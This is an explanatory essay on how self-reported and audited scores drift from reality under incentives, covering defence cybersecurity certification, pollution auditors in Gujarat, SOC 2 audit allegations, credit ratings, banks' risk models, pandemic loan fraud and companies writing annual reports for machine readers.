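An average of +51 would be poor even if every contractor had scored itself honestly, because it means the average contractor admits to missing 59 points' worth of requirements nine years after the standards became compulsory. It also shows that many contractors report less than a perfect score, although nothing in the database would stop them from claiming one. Fear of the False Claims Act may be part of the reason.

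### Outside certification, planned and then suspended

The Pentagon designed CMMC to replace some of this trust with checks. Level 1 covers contractors with less sensitive information, who assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers contractors with controlled unclassified information and uses the full list of 110 requirements. Level 3 covers high-priority programs, which government staff would assess, but those reviews weren't due to start until November 2027.

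The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and let contractors keep assessing themselves. In the second phase, due a year later, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside firm to compete for contracts. The firm's assessors would have read policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested selected controls. A certificate would generally have lasted three years.

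On July 13, 2026, four months before the second phase, the Pentagon suspended it. In a memorandum, the chief information officer called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). The main stated reason was the cost to small businesses.

The Pentagon estimated that a first Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $102,000, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to about $594,000. The estimates differ mostly because the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the requirements, on the grounds that contractors had been obliged to meet them since 2017.

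If the two estimates are roughly comparable, more than four-fifths of the higher figure pays for security that the contractor should already have, or for proving it over the years. A contractor that honestly reported a high score would pay only the smaller amount. So when a company with a high score says that certification would force it to buy new login tools and rebuild its network, the complaint is some evidence that its score is too high. The $102,000 is a more serious objection because companies with sound security pay it too, just as a stricter pass mark burdens firms that were already safe.

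The program also had too few assessors. By late 2025 it had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that the Pentagon hadn't shown this was enough. If assessors worked in teams of three and each team finished one assessment a month, they could complete about 2,500 a year. With three-year certificates, about 7,600 contractors could then be certified at any time, while the Pentagon expected tens of thousands to need a certificate.

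While the suspension lasts, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". It also ordered its offices to remove the outside-certification requirement from open calls for bids. Its request for comments asked industry about, among other things, "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy.

The department's chief information officer said in September that it had received more than 1,100 responses, according to DefenseScoop. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's blog post that summarizes reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 of these responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessments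 as one of several expenses.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the program's task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. As of October 30, no changes had been approved and there was no new deadline.

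The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had failed and that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification." MORSECORP's score supports the claim about self-assessment. But the Cyber AB has an obvious interest in saying that third-party verification is necessary, and outside auditors have problems too.

### Why an auditor might pass a company that should fail

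In most compliance audits, the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Let $V$ be the future profit from the client, and $\lambda$ the amount by which an honest failing report raises the chance of losing it. Let $\pi$ be the probability that somebody exposes a false pass, and $L$ what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the auditor cares only about money, it reports honestly when

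$$\pi L \geq \lambda V$$

Suppose a client brings in $10,000 of profit a year and would normally stay for five years, so the client's future business, $V$, is worth $50,000. If a failing report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, issuing one costs the auditor $30,000 on average. If being caught giving a false pass would cost $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening, a false pass costs $10,000 on average. The auditor is therefore $20,000 better off, on average, passing a company that should fail.

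The condition suggests several remedies. A regulator can raise $\pi$ by rechecking some of the auditor's work, or raise $L$ with bigger penalties. It can also bring $\lambda$ close to zero by choosing the auditor itself, so that the company has no way to take its business elsewhere. In the example, assigning the auditor would be enough even at a 1% chance of exposure. (How often to recheck is a separate calculation, and similar questions about who pays and who may publish arise for assessors who work inside AI companies.)

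A shortage of auditors has a similar effect. If every assessor has a waiting list, losing a client costs little because another takes its place the next week. The shortage that worried the Government Accountability Office might therefore have made assessors more honest in the first CMMC assessments than in later ones, once they had to compete for clients. But busy assessors also have less time to test anything.

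Reputation deters auditors from selling false passes if the people who rely on the reports care which auditor signed them. Auditors' defenders argue that an auditor that sells false passes will eventually lose the trust that makes its reports worth buying. But a customer's purchasing department that only needs a certificate on file has little reason to care who signed it, so the audited company gets the best deal from the most lenient licensed auditor.

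### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested these remedies in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The audits were arranged much like security audits. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

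The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
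4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeated ones.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at factories under the old system to see how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeated measurements put the share at 59%. Out of 100 factories, then, auditors would have given 93 a clean report, and at least 52 of those reports would have been wrong, so a clean report was almost no evidence that a factory met the limit.

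The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit, where real emissions were much less common. An invented reading slightly under the limit passes the factory without looking implausibly good. A regulator could have spotted this cluster from the reports alone. An insurer could look for the same kind of cluster around its own pass mark, but the one in the emissions reports was easier to interpret because repeated measurements ruled out real improvement as the explanation.

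Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, since they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings. This fits the theory of scoring, which predicts that factories will do more to reduce pollution when false readings are harder to get.

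This experiment is the strongest evidence available on whether the way auditors are hired affects what they report, because the researchers assigned the audit systems at random and measured actual emissions separately. It has two limits that matter for security audits. First, it tested four changes together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeated measurements. Second, some security controls are harder to recheck than soot from a chimney. A second visitor can easily check whether an account needs a second factor at login, but not whether managers took a past risk review seriously.

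If CMMC adopted the Gujarat design, the Pentagon would assign assessment firms to contractors, pay the firms from a common fund, and have government staff repeat a sample of their tests. The planned second phase of CMMC let contractors choose and pay the firms themselves. The Pentagon still relies on some government-led assessments during the suspension, so it presumably has staff who could repeat tests, though probably not many.

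### Trust certificates and the websites that bought them

A lenient certificate can be worse than uninformative. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged the websites it certified. Edelman compared its list of certified sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests to find sites that sent spam or spread unwanted software.

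Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites (5.4% versus about 2.5%). The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, the kind most likely to want a seal.

The explanation is adverse selection. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to send its visitors spam gains a lot. If the issuer checks so little that both can get the seal for the same price, the unknown site has more reason to buy it. A strict check would reverse this by making the seal harder for bad sites to get than for good ones. Consistent with that, sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, were slightly safer than average.

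About 946 out of 1,000 sites with a TRUSTe seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so a visitor who treated the seal as a warning would mostly have avoided harmless sites. Because the study compared sites at one point in time, it can't show whether the seal changed anyone's behaviour.

In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. An issuer has a financial incentive to skip rechecks because they cost money and can only lose it clients.

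Compulsory certificates are less exposed to this kind of selection. If every Level 2 contractor needs one, contractors with good security have to apply too. But contractors can still choose their assessor. If one of the 92 firms became known for easy assessments, the contractors with the weakest security would gain most from hiring it, and its certificates would be weaker evidence of good security than those from other firms.

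### Checking the assessors

One protection is to let only competent and honest firms become assessors. In CMMC, The Cyber AB accredits these firms under the Pentagon's supervision. An audit published by the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 found that the department had not carried out this process effectively. Officials had no quality check to ensure that each firm met every requirement before authorization. The inspector general concluded that this raised the risk of unqualified firms assessing contractors.

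The audit examined paperwork and procedure. It didn't find that any firm had certified an insecure contractor, and it couldn't have, since the compulsory assessments hadn't started. But it describes the same problem with assessors that self-reported compliance creates with contractors. The Pentagon can't observe a contractor's security, so it relies on an assessor. It can't observe the assessor's diligence either, so it relies on an accreditation process that consists largely of documents somebody has to check.

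Officials can avoid much of this by repeating a few of the assessor's tests. If an official can log in to a contractor's system without a second factor a week after an assessor certified that this was impossible, the official has reason to doubt both the contractor and the assessor, whatever the accreditation file contains.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

SOC 2 is the most commonly sought security audit in the United States outside the defence industry. A software company hires an accounting firm to examine its controls, and the firm writes a report that the company shows to customers. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor must be independent, design its own tests and reach its own conclusions. The company chooses and pays the auditor,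 as in Gujarat before the experiment, and no regulator routinely repeats the tests.

Companies increasingly prepare for these audits with software that collects evidence and drafts policies. One vendor, Delve, was founded in 2023, promised to make companies compliant in days using AI, and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. In March 2026, a former client writing under a pseudonym accused Delve of faking the process. The accusations (DeepDelver, 2026, in *Delve*) are based on the client's own experience, conversations with other clients, and draft audit reports that became accessible through a publicly shared spreadsheet.

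DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. The post also alleges that the reports were essentially identical across clients. In the most widely circulated count, which Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* relays from the anonymous analysis, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had the same standard text, including its grammatical errors.

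Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It also denies supplying clients with ready-made evidence and describes the materials as standard templates.

The template defence could explain some of the identical text in the 493 reports. Audit reports contain a lot of standard wording, and an honest auditor with 500 similar clients would reuse most of it, mistakes included. Identical text is more suspicious in the parts that should differ, such as the description of the client's systems and the results of each test. The allegation about timing is more serious, because an auditor can reuse a description of how it tests something but can't honestly write down the result before seeing the evidence. If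 the leaked drafts do contain finished conclusions for clients that had submitted nothing, templates don't explain them, although these were drafts and not signed reports.

The post also describes an assessed company's decisions from the inside, as a client of the platform. The company negotiated the price of a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. DeepDelver says the platform then offered policies, a risk assessment and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, all filled in and ready to accept. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done any work.

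By the author's account, the company knew the policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It also closed deals while the trust page contained false claims about its security. If this is accurate, the company misrepresented its security to its customers, though nobody planned to deceive them. Accepting a false document took one click, while correcting it would have taken about a week. The author says the company had doubts, but the list of well-known clients gradually overcame them.

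That account comes from one anonymous author with a grievance, and DeepDelver reports that Delve has blamed jealous competitors for the accusations. The leaked drafts are stronger evidence than the recollections because other people can examine them. But the allegations aren't findings by a court or regulator, and Delve's clients may have had good security that their reports didn't describe.

The startup accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve by April 9, 2026, The Tech reported. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and later restored the main one.

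Customers were badly placed to notice the kind of problem alleged at Delve, whether or not the allegations are true. Each customer normally sees one supplier's report, and a single copy of a template looks like a normal audit report. The similarity became visible only when hundreds of drafts were available together. A large company that collects reports from all its suppliers could use ordinary text-matching software to look for test results that repeat word for word across companies with different systems. It could also choose two or three results after a report is finished and ask the auditor for the evidence behind them.

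## Credit scores, rating models and banks' own risk models

Lending offers the best measurements of how far scores diverge from actual risk once somebody profits from a good score, because lenders record each borrower's score and usually learn within a few years whether the loan was repaid. Customers who rely on a SOC 2 report rarely learn whether it was right. Even in lending, it is hard to tell whether somebody gamed the score or the model was simply wrong.

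### Mortgage lenders that stopped asking questions

US lenders sold about 30% of their new subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit histories) to investors in 1997, and almost 85% in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied how this increase affected the models that investors and rating agencies used to predict defaults.

The models used only *hard* information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the house's value, which is easy to record and pass on. They left out soft information, such as a loan officer's sense that the applicant may soon lose her job, because no outsider can verify it. They failed in four steps:

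1. A lender that keeps its loans pays staff to gather soft information, because turning away a bad borrower saves it a loss.
2. Investors see only the hard information, so they pay the same price for any two loans that look alike on paper.
3. A lender that expects to sell its loans gains nothing from the extra work. It stops doing it and approves everyone whose recorded figures are good enough.
4. Borrowers with a given score are now riskier as a group, but a model fitted to older loans still predicts the older default rate.

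Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 50% chance. As long as loan officers spot the 20 and refuse them, loans at this score default 5% of the time. If the lender approves everyone, the rate rises to 14%, but the model still predicts 5%. The lender has stopped the unrecorded screening that made the score reliable, even though nobody has gamed the score itself.

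To test this, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime mortgages. They used it to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6%. Its predictions were 14.7 percentage points too low for 2005 loans and 25.5 points too low for 2006 loans. When they refitted the model every year, as an analyst would retrain a machine-learned one, its predictions for those two years were still 8.3 and 15.1 points too low.

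For comparison, a model fitted to slightly older loans predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, using borrowers who had documented little of their income, with an average error of about zero. The errors on later loans were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information matters most. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, apparently because lenders had stopped using much else.

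Falling house prices explain only part of the model's failure. The model was already failing on loans made in 2004, even though prices kept rising for two years afterward. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual future change in house prices, which no lender could have known. This shrank the gap from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so house prices account for roughly half of the later failure.

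Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores. An inflated score should fall soon after the borrower gets the loan. Such falls were more common among people with high scores, but the model failed mostly for those with low scores.

Lying about income is harder to rule out. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil used a large mortgage bank's loan records from 2004 to 2008 to estimate that false income figures could account for about half of the difference in late payments between borrowers who fully documented their income and those who didn't. Some of what looks like lost soft information may therefore be misrepresentation by borrowers, although a loan officer with a reason to check would have caught some of it. Default models have also failed in periods when lenders sold hardly any mortgages to private investors, so such sales can't be the only cause.

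### Securities designed with the rating agency's software

Banks often pooled mortgage securities and other debts into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO sells claims on its pool in layers called tranches, and the bottom tranche takes the first losses. If the top tranche makes up 70% of the pool, its investors lose money only if the pool loses more than 30% of its value. A credit rating agency decides how large the top tranche can be and still earn AAA, the best grade. Issuers want it to be large because investors accept a lower interest rate on AAA debt.

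According to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the bankers who designed CDOs had free access to the credit agencies' rating software and often knew the model's output before they asked for a rating. If an agency wouldn't agree to the rating they wanted, the bankers could redesign the deal, or pay a small fee and go to another agency.

Griffin and Tang found that a major rating agency was more lenient than its own model. For 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the share of each that the agency rated AAA with the share its model implied. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and 84% of the adjustments favoured the issuer. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-implied AAA share, the model implied 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. Where the model implied about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

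Known strengths of a deal, such as an experienced manager or an insurance guarantee, did not explain the adjustments. They should have if the analysts were legitimately using their judgment to add facts that the model lacked. Deals with larger adjustments had more downgrades by July 2009. The agency also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

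The data show the adjustments but not the conversations that led to them, so an innocent explanation remains possible. Analysts may have sincerely thought the model was too harsh on weak-looking pools, which the housing crash then hit hardest.

But competition gave agencies a reason to rate generously. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They call this suggestive evidence of ratings shopping, in which an issuer seeks ratings from several agencies and uses the most favorable. An issuer might have had a single rating because the other agencies were stricter, or because it wanted to save a fee.

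### Banks whose own models set their capital

Regulators make banks fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Under the first international rules, Basel I, a €100 loan to a company required €8 of capital however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models and hold less capital against safer loans. A bank could therefore design the model used to assess it, although the regulator had to approve the model first.

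*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. The comparison is unusually good because German banks moved to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time. For a few years, one bank's estimate for a company could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company didn't.

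For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting for this would raise the capital behind an unsecured €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09. The averages across all company loans at the 45 banks that adopted the new approach, from 2008 to 2012, show the same pattern:

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
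|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.76% | 7.92% |

The interest rates are the best evidence against honest error. A bank that thought a borrower was safe would normally charge less, but these banks charged more on the loans they reported as safer. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower estimates of the same firm's risk.

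By 2009, banks' estimates were too low by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Loans outside the new approach showed no such difference. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate didn't suddenly fall, perhaps because a supervisor would have noticed.

One alternative explanation is a "winner's curse". Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the true figure is 0.5%. The first bank needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the loan. Over many loans, the credit register fills up with estimates that are too low, even though no bank deliberately lowered its figures. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates, because a bank that wins by offering better terms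 should charge less. They also stress that they aren't accusing the banks of fraud. The banks seem to have gamed the rules without misrepresenting anything, by using their room for judgment in their own favour.

### Several banks, one borrower

In the United States, banks often share large loans, and the biggest banks give regulators their own estimates of each borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans and credit lines from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

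Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with risk estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.70%. Across portfolios, the gap between low- and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change a typical portfolio's capital requirement by as much as a third.

A bank with little capital may be more relaxed about risk, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The link between capital and risk estimates remained. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged than high-capital banks' estimates did. This suggests that low-capital banks set rates using information they had left out of their reported estimates.

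The link was even stronger in new loans among lead banks, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower. This makes it less likely that the link arises because low-capital banks lend only to companies they honestly rate highly.

One remaining weakness is that some of the banks were still in a trial period, so their estimates didn't yet set their official capital. Another is that the study compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with later defaults, so it can't show whose estimates were right.

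Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is probably honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that default estimates differed substantially across nine large US banks, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links the disagreement to differences in credit models as well as to incentives and private information.

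The German and American studies also use the same formula to support opposite predictions. Required capital rises steeply with the probability of default for the safest borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues expected the most under-reporting on safe loans, because a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital there. Plosser and Santos expected the most on risky loans, because a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected. The banks and the measures differ, so both findings may be correct, but a test that counts as evidence of gaming whichever way it comes out deserves little weight. The same-borrower comparisons and the evidence from interest rates are much stronger.

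### Trading losses as a daily check

Banks also model the risk of their trading, and these models can be checked against actual results every day. A bank reports a *value at risk*, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. It must hold capital of at least three times that figure, so reporting a lower figure reduces the capital it needs. Regulators count the days when losses exceed the reported figure, which are called exceptions.

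*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports these counts for large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average over the whole period was 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 in 2007 to 2009. After a large fall in its equity (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.

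Banks that take different amounts of risk can be compared by their exceptions, the days when losses exceed the reported value at risk. A bank that takes big risks should report a large value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. The comparison also accounts for permanent differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

Some banks' models may still have been honest mistakes that failed in a crisis, and the same crisis may have reduced the banks' equity. Begley and colleagues therefore used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces many of these consequences, so another exception does it less harm. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many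 exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

That result is suggestive, but a bank with five exceptions may also keep having them because its model is slightly worse than that of a bank with four. Begley and colleagues reduced this concern by controlling for past exceptions. Most of the exceptions still come from the crisis years, so bad models probably account for some of the effect.

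The penalty itself is weak, because it raises the multiplier from three to at most four. An honest bank with a value at risk of €100 million holds €300 million in capital. If it instead reports €50 million and gets the maximum penalty, it holds €200 million, a third less. A bank that understates its risk this much loses only if the supervisor also makes it fix the model.

Banks can report lower risk without falsifying anything. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, examined choices that the rules leave open, such as the simulation method and how many years of market data to use. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator, even though their actual market risk was higher.

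### Pandemic loans and automated business lending

In 2020 and 2021, the US Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to small businesses and forgave the loans if firms spent most of the money on wages. A firm could generally borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, so inventing one employee with a salary of $60,000 added $12,500 to the loan. Lenders earned $36.2 billion in fees, according to CFO Dive, and the government took the loss if a loan went bad, so lenders had even less reason to collect soft information than the mortgage lenders of 2006.

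*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) compared online (fintech) lenders with traditional banks using four warning signs: a business not listed in any register, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and a number of jobs that conflicted with the firm's figures in another government program. About 12% of all loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one sign, compared with 23% at fintech lenders (McCombs School of Business, *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*). The share at fintech lenders rose from about 10% early in the program to more than 40% by the end (American Banker, *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*). Applicants may have learned which lenders didn't check.

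A warning sign can have an innocent explanation. A couple who each run a small firm from home would set off the address check, and a payroll figure can be an honest mistake. Griffin and colleagues therefore tested their four signs against seven further measures, which pointed to the same lenders. Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found to Be Much More Likely to OK Suspicious PPP Loans* reports an objection from one lender, Capital Plus, that the government's data wrongly included loans it had refused. Capital Plus said these made up more than 20% of those listed as approved or funded.

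The lenders' customers also differed. *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program*, a rebuttal on the trade blog Future Nexus, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which large banks made over 90% of their pandemic loans to existing clients, compared with 30% for fintech lenders. A bank that already handles a company's payroll knows that the company exists. Some of the gap between banks and fintech lenders therefore reflects what they already knew about applicants rather than how they processed applications.

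Automation alone can't explain the suspicious loans, because the fintech companies Square and Intuit had some of the lowest rates of them. They already sold payment and accounting services to small firms, so they may have had records to compare with the applications.

Word of mouth also contributed to the fraud. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) found in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that fraud spread between socially connected areas, and that those areas often used the same fintech lenders. This weakens the case that a lender's process caused the fraud, since a few social networks could account for much of the fraud at one lender. But people presumably recommend a lender to would-be fraudsters because it approves them.

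Ordinary business lenders that use machine learning have more reason to be careful, because they usually bear at least some of the loss. Their models can also use far more recorded data than the mortgage models did, such as daily bank transactions, so less information about borrowers goes unrecorded. But as with mortgages, if a lender fits its model to loans that staff had screened and then removes the staff, the model will probably predict too few defaults, however many variables it has.

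Bank statements uploaded by applicants give a model more detail than a form does, but applicants can edit the files. The mortgage and pandemic studies cover years when making a convincing fake bank statement took some skill. AI tools have since made it easier, so the older figures may understate how much misrepresentation a lender would face today if it trusted uploaded files.

### Floors on modelled capital and what they cost

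Regulators responded to the evidence on banks' models by revising the Basel rules in 2017. The revision specified more closely how banks must make their estimates and added two kinds of floor. An *input floor* sets the lowest probability of default a bank may use, which is 0.05% for companies. Under an *output floor*, the total risk a bank calculates with its models must be at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The European Union has been phasing in the output floor since 2025.

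The German data give a rough idea of what floors can fix. Behn and colleagues split the modelled loans into four groups by estimated probability of default and calculated the capital that an unsecured €100 loan would need. The last column adds the flat charge from the standard approach:

| Estimated probability of default | Capital using banks' estimates | Capital using actual default rates | Flat charge |
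|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €8 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €8 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €8 |

The input floor would have had very little effect. In the safest group, the average estimated probability of default was 0.06%, already above the floor, while 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted.

The output floor would have done more. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. Their figures imply about €1 trillion of unsecured lending, for which the flat charge would require about €80 billion. The banks' estimates required about €46 billion, and actual default rates would also have required about €80 billion. If these loans were a bank's entire business, a 72.5% floor would raise the total to €58 billion and close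 about a third of the gap. (The real floor covers everything a bank owns, and the revised standard charges vary by type of borrower, so this is only an approximation.)

The flat charge was about right in total and was closer than the models in three of the four groups. But because it is the same for safe and risky companies, it was 31% too high for the safest group and 44% too low for the riskiest. A bank under a flat charge can earn more by lending to a riskier company at a higher interest rate, since the required capital is the same. This was the original complaint about Basel I. The banks' models understated the level of risk but ranked the four groups correctly.

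An output floor brings back part of that problem. Once a bank's total is below the floor, replacing a safe borrower with a risky one may not raise its capital requirement. The floor also penalizes a bank whose borrowers really are safe. If a bank models its risk honestly and gets half the standard figure, the floor raises its required capital from €4 to €5.80 per €100 of loans, an increase of 45%.

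Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour going further towards simple rules such as a *leverage ratio*, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however risky they are. A bank cannot use a risk model to lower that requirement, but holding safer assets does not lower it either.

Supervisors can also check the models directly, which preserves more of their accuracy but takes more resources. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

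Both floors limit only how low a bank's measured risk can go. A capital ratio divides capital by measured risk, so a bank can also raise the ratio by reporting more capital. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* found that banks did this when European regulators told them to raise their ratios in 2011. The banks reported substantially more regulatory capital by reducing the deductions that the rules apply to it, without a matching increase in shareholders' equity or any reduction in risk.

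## Documents written for machine readers

Investors, insurers and customers now use software to score annual reports, security policies and sustainability reports. A company that knows software will score a document can choose the words and layout that score well, and it can make these changes quickly without altering any facts. Prose is harder to check than a bank's risk estimates, which a supervisor can eventually compare with actual defaults.

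### Annual reports and a list of negative words

The best evidence comes from the annual and quarterly reports that listed American companies file with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016. They estimated how many of a company's readers were machines using the SEC website's log of every download. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, and added requests from known web crawlers. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. The heaviest downloaders included hedge funds that trade by algorithm, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, so at least some of the machines were probably reading the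 filings and not just storing them.

A company can use past downloads of its reports to estimate who will download the next one, so Cao and colleagues measured expected machine readership by the average number of machine downloads over the previous four quarters. When this average was one standard deviation higher, a company's filings were 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations easier for software to parse, thanks to features such as clearly labelled tables. Other downloads had no such relationship with format.

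Few people would object to tidier tables, since they help honest readers. Changes in wording are more contentious. Investors have often used software to judge a report's tone by counting negative words. An older Harvard list, made for general English, classes words such as "liability" as negative, although they are routine in financial reports. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the standard for software. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

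Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, a company with machine readership one standard deviation higher cut its use of words from the new list by an additional 0.09 to 0.11 per 100 words of text. The average was 1.63, so a report of 30,000 words would lose about 30 of its 490 negative words. Use of the Harvard words didn't fall. The words that companies dropped most often included "restructuring", "termination" and "restatement".

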